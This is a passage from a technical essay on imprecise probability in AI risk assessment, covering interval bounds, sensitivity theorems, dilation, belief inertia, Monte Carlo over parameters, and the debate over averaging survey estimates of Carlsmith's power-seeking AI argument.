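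*Probability boxes on totally preordered spaces for multivariate modelling* (2011) describes a model at the Fréchet extreme as "completely vacuous about the dependence structure". Analysts often know more about the dependence than that. Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, use an imprecise copula instead. A copula is a function that combines the distributions of separate variables into a joint distribution, and an imprecise copula is a pair of bounds on that function. They carry the bounds through a neural network layer by layer to get guaranteed limits on the probability that its output is safe. They also track the dependence that the network creates, since the units in a layer all receive the same inputs.

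### Artificial width

A calculation that loses track of such connections produces bounds wider than the assumptions justify, as plain interval arithmetic did for the probability of a flag. Rewriting the formula can sometimes prevent this. Suppose two independent safeguards fail with probabilities a and b, each between 0.1 and 0.4, and harm follows if at least one fails. The probability of harm can be written in two ways that are equal for any exact values:

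a + b − ab = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

Putting the intervals into the right-hand side gives 0.19 to 0.64, which is exact. The left-hand side gives 0.04 to 0.79, where the upper bound comes from using 0.4 for a and b in the sum but 0.1 for both in the product. Interval arithmetic is exact for a quantity that occurs only once, as Miralles-Dolz and colleagues note for the correlation in their formula. For most larger networks, every formula repeats some quantity, so the analyst needs one of the exact methods.

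Exact methods can't help if the specification itself repeats an unknown quantity as if each occurrence were separate. Suppose the same classifier checks a user's request and then the model's answer, and its unknown miss rate x is between 0.1 and 0.4 both times. If its errors are independent given x, it misses the request but catches the answer with probability x(1 − x), which is between 0.09 and 0.24. An analyst who fills in two separate tables, each with the interval 0.1 to 0.4, gets 0.06 to 0.36. This range is twice as wide as it should be because the two tables, like the separate rows for E earlier, leave out a known link, which here is that both checks have the same miss rate.

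The widening is worst in comparisons between two policies. Suppose a new measure would halve the probability that the safeguard fails in the running example. This would halve the risk of harm whatever the true values are, so the range would fall from between 0.1% and 7.2% to between 0.05% and 3.6%. The same unknown numbers appear in both calculations. If the analyst subtracts one range from the other as if they were unrelated, the measure appears to do anything from increasing the risk by 3.5 percentage points to reducing it by 7.15. The analyst should instead compute bounds on the difference directly, which gives a reduction of between 0.05 and 3.6 points.

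### How far one input can move the answer

When a network is too large for exact calculation, a theorem can still limit the effect of changing one number. Chan and Darwiche (2011), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, measure changes in odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Suppose an analyst changes one row in the table of a yes-or-no variable. They prove that the odds of any event, given any evidence, change by at most the same factor as the odds in that row. In logarithms,

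|ln O′(y | e) − ln O(y | e)| ≤ |ln O′(x | u) − ln O(x | u)|,

where O stands for the odds before the change and O′ for the odds after it, x is the entry for parent values u, and y is the event in question given evidence e. The result holds for any graph, provided the entry is neither 0 nor 1.

The interval for S runs from 0.1 to 0.4 around a point estimate of 0.25. The odds are 1 to 3 at 0.25, 2 to 3 at 0.4, and 1 to 9 at 0.1. Moving S to 0.4 therefore doubles its odds and can at most double the odds of harm, while moving it to 0.1 cuts its odds to a third and can at most do the same to the odds of harm. Because more safeguard failures can only increase harm in this network, the probability of harm must stay between 0.59% and 3.4%. The exact range is 0.7% to 2.8%, so the theorem gives fairly close bounds without requiring an analysis of the rest of the network.

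If several inputs change, the analyst can apply the theorem to each in turn and multiply the factors. Doing this for C, S and H gives a range from 0.06% to 13.9%, which contains the exact range of 0.1% to 7.2% but is much wider. *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (2012) gives a version for changes to a whole table. For every complete combination of events, it divides the probability after the change by the probability before. The limit on the change in the odds is the largest of these ratios divided by the smallest. When S changes from 0.25 to 0.4, combinations with a failure become 1.6 times as probable and those without one 0.8 times, and 1.6/0.8 again gives a factor of 2.

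The theorem only limits how much effect an input can have, and many inputs have far less. In Chan and Darwiche's small network about a building's fire alarm, the probability of fire is 0.25 given smoke but no report of people leaving. An analyst could raise it to 0.5 by increasing the prior probability of fire from 0.01 to 0.03. Increasing the probability that people leave when there is no alarm would also work, but it would have to rise from 0.001 to 0.923. An expert who is unsure whether that probability is 0.001 or 0.1 therefore doesn't need to settle it for this question.

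One can sometimes tell in advance that a wide interval will barely affect the answer. If nothing has been observed, moving an entry from one end of its interval to the other changes the answer by at most the interval's width times the probability that its row applies. A row for a situation that arises once in a thousand cases can therefore shift the answer by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if its interval is vacuous. That shift is negligible if the risk is 20%, but it is as large as the lower bound on harm in the running example. Evidence can also make the rare situation probable, in which case the row matters much more.

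Inputs close to 0 or 1 need particular care because small changes in them can change the answer a lot. Given a report of people leaving but no smoke, the fire-alarm network gives a probability of 0.50 that somebody tampered with the alarm. Increasing the prior probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 raises this to 0.65. A change from 0.001 to 0.01 is smaller in absolute terms, but it multiplies the odds by about ten. Many parameters in models of catastrophe are this small, and an expert's sense that two such numbers are "about the same" is a poor guide to whether they give similar answers.

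The theorem gives no useful bound when an entry is exactly zero. *Finding an ε-close Variation of Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2023) notes that the distance between two networks becomes infinite when a parameter changes from or to zero. If the true probability of harm is 1% where the running example has a zero, the total rises from 1.75% to 2.65%.

### When the graph is wrong

Chan and Darwiche assume that the network's structure is correct, and all bounds computed from a credal network depend on the same assumption. If the structure is wrong, even a wide interval can exclude the true probability.

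In the earlier example, two safeguards each fail with probability between 5% and 15%, and the graph has no arrow between them, so the bounds on a double failure are 0.25% and 2.25%. Suppose that, unknown to the analyst, one attacker in ten is highly skilled. Each safeguard fails against 55% of skilled attackers' attempts and 5% of everyone else's, and the two failures are independent given the attacker's skill. Overall, each safeguard still fails 10% of the time, the middle of its interval, but both fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.25%. The analyst's upper bound was nine times the lower bound and was still too low, because the graph left out attacker skill, a common cause of both failures.

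Missing routes to harm have a simpler effect, which is to raise the total probability. Carlsmith says that his estimate is a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, because they could occur without all six premises being true. For instance, developers might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also leaves out other kinds of catastrophe, such as AI giving the wrong people too much power. If the six-step chain really has a probability of 10%, and some other route leads to catastrophe in 5% of the remaining cases, the total is 14.5%, which is above the 12.7% upper bound even though every premise is within its interval.

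The analyst can add a variable for "other causes" to the graph. If these cause a catastrophe in at most 10% of the cases where the chain does not, the range becomes 1.6% to 21.4%. However, there is rarely any evidence for such a cap, and a vacuous interval (0% to 100%) would raise the upper bound to 100%. The lower bound stays at 1.6% because other causes can only add risk. It would be too high if the graph omitted something that prevents harm, such as an overlooked safeguard.

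Engineers can limit this problem when they know a machine's parts and how each can fail. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical risk assessment relies on specifying in advance how a system can fail, which is a poor fit for AI systems in open-ended settings. An analyst can draw several plausible graphs and report the lowest and highest bounds across them, but this doesn't help with a route that is missing from every graph. Carlsmith similarly suspects that specific visions of the future like the one in his own argument are generally wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered.

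## Can evidence narrow the bounds?

If bounds are wide because analysts know too little, learning more should narrow them. In the running example, the evaluation result is evidence about C, the dangerous capability. An analyst with a credal set updates it member by member, which means conditioning every distribution in the set on the evidence and then taking the smallest and largest results. This is the generalized Bayes rule, which Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, write as

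lower P(A | B) = min { P(A and B) / P(B) : P in K },

with a maximum instead of a minimum for the upper probability. The evidence B needs a positive probability under every member, since otherwise the rule would divide by zero.

### One evaluation result

The calculation is easiest in odds. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of C by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is harmless. The likelihood ratio of a flag lies between 3 and 18. A clean result (no flag) has a probability of 0.1 to 0.4 if the model is dangerous and 0.8 to 0.95 if it is harmless, so its likelihood ratio lies between about 0.105 (0.1/0.95) and 0.5 (0.4/0.8).

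| | Odds of C | Highest odds divided by lowest | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evaluation | 0.25 to 1.5 | 6 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| After a clean result | 0.026 to 0.75 | 28.5 | 0.026 to 0.429 |
| After a flag | 0.75 to 27 | 36 | 0.429 to 0.964 |

Each result moves the interval in the expected direction but increases the ratio between the odds at its ends. The interval for the log-odds of C starts ln 6 = 1.79 wide, and the interval for the logarithm of the clean result's likelihood ratio is ln 4.75 = 1.56 wide. These widths add, so after a clean result the log-odds interval is ln 28.5 = 3.35 wide. A test with exactly known error rates would shift the log-odds interval without widening it. If the flag rates were exactly 0.75 and 0.125, a clean result would put the probability of C between 0.067 and 0.30, and the ratio of the odds would still be 6.

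The interval can still get narrower when measured in probability rather than odds, because two numbers close to zero differ little even when one is many times the other. Five clean results would bring the upper bound on C down to 4.5%, although the highest odds would then be over 14,000 times the lowest. This assumes the five tests make their errors independently. If they tend to miss the same problems, five clean results may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

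After a clean result, the probability of harm is between 0.013% and 5.1%, and after a flag it is between 0.21% and 11.6%. Both ranges include the 2% limit for a release, so neither result settles the decision. The point estimates, 0.7% after a clean result and 3.5% after a flag, would each settle it.

### When every result widens the interval

Gathering evidence can also widen an interval, whatever the result. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a second coin of unknown bias, whose probability p of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1. The probability that the two coins match is 0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p), which is exactly 0.5 for every p. If the person then looks at the fair coin and sees heads, the coins match with probability p. If it shows tails, they match with probability 1 − p. Either way, the probability of a match widens from 0.5 to the whole interval between 0 and 1.

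Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, studied when probability intervals dilate. An interval dilates if every possible result of an observation leads to a wider interval that contains the original one.

An evaluation of unknown quality would have this effect in the running example. Suppose both flag rates lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so a flag could indicate either danger or safety. The likelihood ratio is then between 0.43 and 2.33 for either result, and the interval for C widens from 0.2–0.6 to 0.10–0.78 whether or not the evaluation flags the model.

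The original evaluation can't cause dilation because every distribution in the set makes a flag at least three times as probable from a dangerous model as from a harmless one. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of C in every distribution, so the upper bound falls. Gong and Meng cite Seidenfeld and Wasserman's general condition that dilation can occur only if the set includes a distribution in which the event and the evidence are independent. This condition is not sufficient, and Nielsen and Stewart's *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* shows that some published attempts at a complete description fail.

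Researchers disagree about whether dilation is a defect. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that it conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if the two coins match. Before looking at the fair coin, a person would pay up to 50 cents for the ticket. After looking, their lower probability of a match is 0, so they are no longer committed to paying anything. Someone who expects this might prefer not to look. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) concludes instead that the original 0.5 may have been too precise, the later interval too imprecise, or both.

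A defender can reply that the interval is wide because knowledge is missing, and that it should be. The 0.5 for a match did not reflect any knowledge of the second coin, because its unknown bias cancelled out. Once the analyst sees how the fair coin landed, the bias no longer cancels out. Similarly, the analyst could keep C at 0.2 to 0.6 by ignoring an evaluation of unknown quality, but that would mean treating the result as irrelevant without any grounds for doing so.

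Gong and Meng show that the answer can also depend on how the evidence came about. In their example, which they take from the statistician Andrew Gelman, a boxer is about to fight a wrestler, and nobody knows anything about their chances. Someone tosses a fair coin, and a witness later reports that it landed heads if and only if the boxer won. If the witness merely saw both results and noticed that they matched, the generalized Bayes rule reasonably leaves the boxer's chance of winning anywhere from 0 to 1. But if the witness means that the coin toss somehow determined who won, the boxer's chance should be exactly one half.

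### Other updating rules

Bradley and Steele's *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation* considers two ways to avoid dilation: changing the updating rule and ruling out credal sets that dilate. In the running example, an analyst could rule out such sets by assuming that a flag is never a sign of safety, if there is evidence for this.

Gong and Meng illustrate the difficulty of changing the rule with three prisoners, one of whom, chosen at random, will get parole while the other two are executed. Prisoner 1 asks the guard to name another prisoner who will be executed, and the guard truthfully names prisoner 2. If prisoner 1 is getting parole, the guard could have named either of the others, and the probability d that he would name prisoner 2 is unknown. Prisoner 1's chance of parole is then d/(1 + d), which is between 0 and 1/2. The range is the same if the guard names prisoner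 3, so the original probability of 1/3 dilates.

Dempster's rule, from the theory of belief functions, finds the upper probability by dividing the largest P(A and B) by the largest P(B), even if these come from different members of the set. The Geometric rule finds the lower probability by dividing the smallest P(A and B) by the smallest P(B). Whichever name the guard gives, prisoner 1's chance is exactly 1/2 under Dempster's rule and exactly 0 under the Geometric rule.

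Both rules avoid the wide interval, but a prisoner who follows either one can be sold a set of bets that is certain to lose him money. Before the guard speaks, prisoner 1 thinks he will die with probability 2/3, so he would pay 65 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if he dies. After the guard speaks, a prisoner using Dempster's rule would also pay 45 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if he lives. Exactly one ticket pays out, so he spends $1.10 to get $1.

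Gong and Meng prove that the generalized Bayes rule never causes a sure loss of this kind. They also prove that it never gives narrower intervals than the other two rules, and that it can't narrow a vacuous interval, which represents complete ignorance. Dempster's rule sometimes can, but none of the three rules can both narrow a vacuous interval and always avoid a sure loss.

### Why complete ignorance persists

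In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, Rinard (2013) gives an example of a vacuous interval that never changes. Either all the marbles in an urn are green or exactly a tenth of them are, and you know nothing about which, so you give the all-green hypothesis an interval from 0 to 1. After someone draws four billion marbles with replacement, all of them green, the interval is still 0 to 1.

Each green marble multiplies the odds of the all-green hypothesis by ten. After n green marbles, a member that began with odds of 1 to 10ⁿ has reached even odds. But the set also contains members that began with far lower odds, and these still give the hypothesis a very low probability. The set as a whole therefore covers the same range as before, even though every member has moved towards the truth. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Excluding only 0 and 1 doesn't help, because the open interval still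 contains members arbitrarily close to either end.

Suppose the analyst has no idea whether the AI model has the dangerous capability, then runs ten independent tests, all with clean results. Each result has a likelihood ratio of exactly 0.5, so together they divide the odds of the capability by 1,024.

| Interval for C before the tests | Upper bound after ten clean tests |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.9% |
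| 0.01 to 0.99 | 8.8% |
| 0.001 to 0.999 | 49% |
| 0.0001 to 0.9999 | 91% |
| everything between 0 and 1 | still vacuous |

Every row uses the same evidence. Moving the initial upper bound from 0.99 to 0.999, which an analyst might consider a trivial change, raises the final upper bound from about 9% to about 49%.

The philosopher James Joyce accepts inertia in such cases. In a defence that Vallinder quotes in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, he argues that learning requires a view on how one's opinions should respond to data, and that someone who knows nothing at all has no such view. This reasonably describes extreme ignorance, but it hardly describes someone in Rinard's example, who knows exactly how probable a green marble is under each hypothesis.

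Vallinder's main objection is that inertia would affect almost every belief. Joyce wants a credal set to include every distribution compatible with the evidence, because choosing among them would go beyond the evidence. Vallinder argues that this requires a vacuous interval for nearly every claim about the world before any evidence arrives. The interval then stays vacuous unless the evidence logically settles the claim. An AI risk analyst who followed this principle strictly could never learn from an evaluation that is sometimes wrong.

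### Tests that can be wrong

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model appears to escape the problem. It starts with a vacuous interval for the next trial but still learns from counts, because its set of priors is near-ignorant, meaning vacuous about some questions but not all. With s = 2, the model allows any probability that the safeguard fails against the first attack, but the probability that it fails against the first and holds against the second can be at most 1/6. That probability would be 1/4 if the attacks were independent with a known failure rate of one half. The model thus assumes something about how much results vary, which lets it learn.

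Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, show that this kind of learning can fail if observations are imperfect. They assume that the analyst can't see the variable of interest directly, only an indicator with known error probabilities, such as a medical test for an illness. Let θ be the unknown chances and f(θ) a bounded, continuous quantity that the analyst wants to estimate. The theorem has two conditions:

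1. Before any data, the set of priors is vacuous about f, so the lower and upper expected values of f are its minimum and maximum.
2. The probability of the observed data, P(data | θ), is continuous in θ and greater than zero for every θ.

In that case, updating on the data leaves the lower and upper expected values of f at its minimum and maximum. The second condition only needs to hold at and near the points where f is smallest and largest.

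Suppose an automatic grader checks whether each of 200 attacks got past the safeguard and reports that none did. If the grader is never wrong, Walley's model with s = 2 puts the probability that the next attack gets past between 0 and 0.0099. If the grader has a one-in-a-thousand chance of mislabeling each attack, whether or not the attack got past, the interval is 0 to 1, and it is still 0 to 1 if that chance is one in a million.

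This happens because the set contains priors that make it almost certain that the safeguard always fails. If it always fails, the grader must have made 200 errors in a row, which has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. But some priors give even less probability to every other possibility, so the evidence hardly changes them. With a perfect grader, one successful defence would prove that the safeguard does not always fail, and these priors would have to change.

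Piatti and colleagues note that users of Walley's model normally treat their observations as perfect. They find this hard to justify in theory but acknowledge that it has produced useful results, and they don't resolve the conflict. Applying the model to the grader's labels and then correcting for errors doesn't work either. If the grader is wrong 1% of the time in each direction, 200 attacks with no reported failures give a corrected lower bound of about minus 1%.

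### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to exclude the extreme members. Piatti and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which this made learning possible, but they say that the cut-off is arbitrary and needs a justification. In the grader example, the exact cut-off hardly matters. With an error rate of one in a thousand, restricting the initial guess in Walley's model to between 0.01 and 0.99 gives an upper bound of 0.98%. Moving the upper limit of that guess to 0.999999 raises the bound only to 0.99%. The cut-off largely determined the answer for C, because the ten clean tests were much weaker evidence.

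Rinard argues for excluding the extremes from the start. Suppose one urn contains a million marbles, all green except one, and another contains marbles of unknown colours. You should be more confident of drawing green from the first urn. This must hold for every member of your credal set, so no member can give green from the unknown urn a probability of 0.999999 or more. This argument rules out intervals that reach 1, but an analyst can't use it to choose between 0.99 and 0.999 as the upper bound.

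A cut-off on the starting probability can also fail to prevent inertia. Vallinder considers a coin of unknown bias and a credal set in which the starting probability of heads lies between, say, 0.1 and 0.9. After 500 heads in 1,000 flips, the interval can still extend well above 0.5, because the set could include a member that treats the coin as if it had already landed heads 8,300 times and tails 1,700 times. This member starts at 0.83 and falls only to 0.80. Vallinder proves that, whatever the flips show, for every value in the starting interval some member of the set ends at that value.

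To learn, the analyst also has to limit the weight of each member's starting guess, as Walley does by fixing s. Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio between the two imaginary counts instead, but this alone isn't enough, because the stubborn member above has a ratio of less than 5 to 1 and would satisfy such a limit.

Another remedy is to discard members that predicted the evidence badly. The version Vallinder discusses keeps only those that gave the observed result a probability above some threshold. Suppose the interval for C is vacuous, the flag rates are exactly 0.75 and 0.125, and the threshold is 0.3. One clean result then narrows the interval to between 0 and 0.77. But the final interval depends on the order of the results. A clean result followed by a flag gives 0.70 to 0.95, while a flag followed by a clean result gives 0.40 to 0.77. With a threshold of 0.5, either order discards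 every member and leaves no interval.

Vallinder adds that both remedies go beyond the evidence, which Joyce used sets to avoid. This is a serious problem for Joyce's principle but a smaller one for a risk analyst, who has already made judgments in choosing the graph and the intervals. The analyst can report the cut-off and show how the bounds change when it changes, as in the table of ten clean tests.

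Other philosophers think that inertia is avoidable. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that it does not arise for a large class of imprecise beliefs, and Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, proposes constraints on the credal set as a whole. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* finds that the philosopher Henry Kyburg's system, where conditioning is only a special case, avoids inertia in a very broad range of circumstances. Accepting inertia may also have another drawback, since according to Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, it can make a person's beliefs depend on whether they thought of a new possibility before or after they received the evidence.

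### One case and many cases

Testing one AI model gives the analyst evidence about that model, but if the test's error rates are uncertain, the result also widens the interval for the log-odds of C. The error rates are easier to learn because the company can run the evaluation on many models whose capabilities it already knows.

Suppose the evaluation flags 75 of 100 dangerous models and 12 of 96 harmless ones. With s = 2, the intervals for the flag rates shrink to 0.735–0.755 and 0.122–0.143. A clean result for the new model now puts C between 6.5% and 31.7%, instead of between 2.6% and 42.9%. The highest odds are 6.6 times the lowest, compared with 6 times before the result, so nearly all the remaining width in C comes from its starting interval of 0.2 to 0.6.

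The company can study the safeguard in the same way. If 50 of 200 realistic attacks get through, the interval for S shrinks to between 0.248 and 0.257. Together with the better-understood evaluation, this lowers the upper bound on harm after a clean result from 5.1% to 2.4%, which is still above the 2% limit. Testing more attacks on the safeguard would not bring the bound below the limit, because even a failure rate of exactly 0.25 gives 2.4%.

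No such counts exist for H, but the decision can be made without them. A clean result from another evaluation of the same quality would bring the upper bound on the probability of harm to just under 1%, provided the two evaluations don't miss the same problems.

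## Would a distribution over the parameters do better?

The upper bound of 12.7% on Carlsmith's argument requires the probabilities of all six premises to be at the top of their ranges at once. An analyst who finds that far-fetched can put a distribution on each probability and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws one value for each premise, multiplies the six values, and repeats this thousands of times. The products form a second-order distribution, which shows how probable different values of the risk are.

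### Where the narrower range comes from

The simplest choice is a uniform distribution over each range, which makes every value equally probable, with the values for different premises drawn independently. The middle 90% of the products then run from about 3.1% to 7.4%. The top of that span is 2.3 times the bottom, while the upper bound from the intervals is nearly 8 times the lower one. But other distributions fit the same six ranges.

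| What the analyst assumes about the six values | Middle 90% of the products | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, independent | 3.1% to 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Triangular with the peak in the middle, independent | 3.6% to 6.6% | 5.0% |
| Always at one end or the other, with equal probability, independent | 2.2% to 9.3% | 5.0% |
| Uniform, but all six rise and fall together | 1.8% to 11.6% | 5.7% |
| Nothing beyond the ranges | none (bounds of 1.6% to 12.7%) | anywhere in the bounds |

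Most of the narrowing comes from assuming that the draws are independent. The chance that all six premises land in the top tenth of their ranges is one in a million if the draws are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Carlsmith's errors may well be correlated, so the fourth row is at least as believable as the first.

The assumed shapes of the distributions also affect the result. Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, asked an email list of risk analysts to characterise the product of two quantities, given only that one lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5. About two-thirds of the 55 people who replied gave the interval from 0.06 to 0.2. Almost a third wanted a probabilistic answer, and most of these proposed a simulation with uniform distributions. The simulated products fall in the same interval but cluster in the middle.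 Only 11% of the draws are above 0.16, although values above 0.16 make up 29% of the interval. Ferson objects that nothing in the problem justifies this clustering, since the product could be exactly 0.2 every time.

Another of his examples concerns the chance that the product of two variables exceeds a critical level. He gives both distributions exactly but doesn't specify how the variables are related. A simulation that assumes independence gives a chance of 6.5%, but the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 25%. Rerunning the simulation with every correlation from −1 to +1 doesn't generally recover the whole range, because correlation describes only one kind of dependence.

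### When the average is enough

A defender of distributions can accept all this and still point to the last column of the table. In the three rows with independent draws, the average is 5.0% whatever the shape. For independent parameters θ₁ to θₙ, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

E[θ₁ × θ₂ × … × θₙ] = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] × … × E[θₙ].

In the running example, any independent distributions with averages of 0.4, 0.25 and 0.175 give an expected probability of harm of 1.75%, the same as the point estimates. Someone who chooses by expected utility, which weights each outcome's value by its probability, needs only that figure to decide on the release. Two analysts who agree on the three averages should therefore make the same choice, however much they disagree about the spread.

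This is the strongest argument for plain point estimates, and it fails when one unknown number enters the product twice. Take the classifier that checks both the request and the answer. Suppose its miss rate x is uniform between 0.1 and 0.4, and its two checks err independently once x is fixed. Multiplying the average by itself gives 0.25² = 6.25% for the probability that it misses both times. The correct figure is

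E[x²] = E[x]² + variance of x = 0.0625 + 0.0075 = 7%.

The gap is small because the range is narrow and there are only two checks. Suppose instead that the miss rate is either 0 or 0.5, with equal probability, and that the developer runs six checks with the same classifier. The average is still 0.25, and raising it to the sixth power gives a 0.024% chance that all six checks miss. The correct probability is 0.78%, which is 32 times as high. A point estimate of 0.25 is therefore sound for one check but far too optimistic when used for all six.

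The spread also determines how far an analyst should revise an estimate after seeing new data. Suppose two analysts both put the safeguard's failure rate at 0.25, one as confidently as if it came from 4 trials and the other as if it came from 100. If the safeguard fails in the next trial, the first should raise the estimate to 0.4 and the second only to 0.257.

A distribution can also give the probability that the risk exceeds a limit, which a point estimate or an interval cannot. If C, S and H in the running example are independent and uniform over their intervals, the average risk is 1.75%, but there is a 33% probability that the risk is above the 2% limit. A regulator might permit the release based on the average but refuse it based on the 33%. The interval, from 0.1% to 7.2%, shows only that the risk could exceed the limit. However, the 33% depends on the assumptions of uniformity and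 independence, and the analyst has no more evidence for these than for the point estimates.

### Mean against median

In 2022, Bates, a health-economics modeller, applied simulation to a version of Carlsmith's chain in *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay posted online under the name Froolow. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for a probability at each step. A computer then picked one person's answer to each question at random, multiplied the answers, and did this 5,000 times. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used the same method in 2018 to argue that an apparently empty universe should not surprise us.

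About half of the simulated products were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or more. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk from out-of-control AI is low. The products skew low because high answers can't offset low ones when probabilities are multiplied. An answer of 10% cuts the product to a tenth, while an answer of 100% leaves it unchanged.

To see the effect with just two premises, suppose each has a probability of either 3% or 33%, and both values are equally likely. The four possible products are 0.09%, 0.99%, 0.99% and 10.89%. Three of the four are below 1%, but the mean is 3.24% because the last product is so much larger than the rest. With Carlsmith's figures and a margin of only 0.1, the median and the mean hardly differ (4.9% and 5.0%). They differ much more when the answers to a question span orders of magnitude, as some did in the survey.

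The essay's headline figure of 1.6% was the geometric mean of the odds, found by multiplying the odds of n results together and taking the nth root. Readers disputed whether this was the right summary. Different ways of averaging the same answers give very different figures.

| Calculation from the survey answers | Risk |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the odds for each question, then multiply | 18.7% |
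| Ordinary average for each question, then multiply | 9.74% |
| Simulate, then take the ordinary average | 9.65% |
| Simulate, then take the median | about 3% |
| Simulate, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% |

The two middle figures, 9.74% and 9.65%, are close because the simulation drew the answers independently, so its average should equal the product of the answers' averages. Bates attributed the small gap to missing answers.

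In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, an employee of the FTX Foundation argued that only the ordinary average gives a fair betting rate. Suppose pressing a button either wins $80 or loses $20, and the probability of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The ordinary average is 25%, so pressing the button gains $5 on average. Someone who used the geometric mean of the odds, which corresponds to a probability of about 9%, would refuse this good bet. The argument seems decisive for a single bet on whether catastrophe happens. The commenter did, however, accept the geometric mean for pooling several experts' forecasts into one.

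Bates replied that any single summary discards the useful information in the distribution. If one bad electrician wired some of the homes in a district, those homes might have a 50% chance of fire each year and the others 1%. An owner who doesn't know who wired their house may face a 10% risk on average, but should find out before choosing between selling it and doing nothing. This is a good argument for looking at the distribution if its spread corresponds to something a person could find out.

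A distribution over the parameters may not do better in the survey. One respondent might think that survival depends on a coin toss that nothing can influence. Another might be unsure whether AI is easy or hard to make safe, and expect a 99% chance of survival in one case and 1% in the other. Both would answer 50%, so the simulation treats them identically, although research would help the second far more than the first. It does record disagreement between people. Commenters also noticed that multiplying one person's six answers tended to give a higher figure than multiplying six answers drawn at random from all respondents. This suggests that a person who is pessimistic about one premise is usually pessimistic about the others, and drawing the answers independently ignores that correlation. When Bates removed the most extreme tenth of the answers, the headline figure rose from 1.6% to about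 7%.

### Should belief be precise?

The choice of method reflects an older dispute about what form a rational person's uncertainty takes. O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) argue that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty. They were responding to a 2002 workshop in Albuquerque built around "challenge problems" about expert uncertainty, which they considered unrepresentative of what experts can provide. In their view, the imprecision is in the expert's statements, and a Bayesian can use further probabilities to quantify it.

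The statistician Dennis Lindley had defended a similar view in the 1980s. He showed that if people's numerical statements of uncertainty are scored once the facts are known, then under fairly mild conditions on the scoring rule, sensible answers have to obey the rules of probability, if necessary after a change of scale.

Elga's argument for sharp probabilities uses two bets, offered one after the other. The first loses $10 if a hypothesis is true and wins $15 if it is false, while the second wins $15 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. A person with a single probability will never refuse both, because refusing the first requires a probability above 0.6 and refusing the second requires one below 0.4. But a person whose interval runs from 0.2 to 0.8 may refuse each bet and so miss the certain $5. Levi had described refusing both as consistent,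 but Elga thinks it shows that something is wrong with the interval. Defenders of sets can reply that every distribution in the set values the pair at $5, so someone who sees both bets coming can plan to accept them, though they still need a rule that makes the person follow the plan.

Walley thought that the precision of a probability should depend on the amount of information behind it. A Bayesian can answer that the spread of a second-order distribution already reflects that amount, as with the analysts who had 4 trials and 100. Joyce replies that such a distribution commits a person to far more exact comparisons than their ignorance justifies. If someone knows nothing about a coin's bias and puts a uniform distribution on its chance of heads, every number of heads from 0 to 100 in the next 100 tosses is equally probable, so the probability of fewer than 17 is exactly 17/101. They are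 then committed to considering fewer than 17 heads very slightly more probable than rolling a one with a fair die.

Ferson and Ginzburg (1996), in *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*, raise a more practical objection to the nested simulations that risk analysts often use to separate chance from ignorance. An outer loop draws the unknown parameters, and an inner loop simulates the chance events given those parameters. They argue that this often requires assumptions the analyst can't justify. In his solo paper, Ferson allows that a uniform distribution may be reasonable for a single unknown number, but objects to it where probabilities stand for frequencies. His objection therefore applies better to the safeguard's failure rate, which testers can measure by counting failures, than to Carlsmith's premises, which concern one course of history.

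In his doctoral thesis, the philosopher Seamus Bradley defends sets of probabilities and criticises three kinds of argument for a single precise probability: those from bets that guarantee a loss, those that derive a probability from consistent preferences, and those from accuracy. The arguments from preference, for instance, usually assume that a person can rank any two options, but someone with an indeterminate probability says they cannot.

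Even committed Bayesians admit that experts rarely supply a whole distribution. Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) note that a few stated percentiles don't determine a unique distribution, and that the usual remedy of fitting a convenient curve forces the expert's beliefs into that curve and ignores all the others that would fit. Suppose an expert gives even odds that an unknown probability of harm is below 1%, and is 95% sure that it is below 10%. A lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) through those two points has an average a little under 3%. But the expert's two statements allow any average from 0.95% to 10%, depending on where the values lie within the stated limits, so the 3% comes from the choice of curve.

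### Between an interval and a distribution

Ferson (2007), in *Rough but ready tools for calculations under variability and uncertainty*, says that analysts who use probability theory claim more than they know, while those who use interval analysis claim less. Several methods are designed to avoid both faults.

A probability box, or p-box, is a pair of curves that bound an unknown distribution. For each value, the curves give the smallest and largest probability that the quantity lies below it. The expert's two percentiles define such a box, which limits the average to between 0.95% and 10%. In *Whereof one cannot speak*, Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya treat cases where the analyst knows only limits such as a minimum and maximum.

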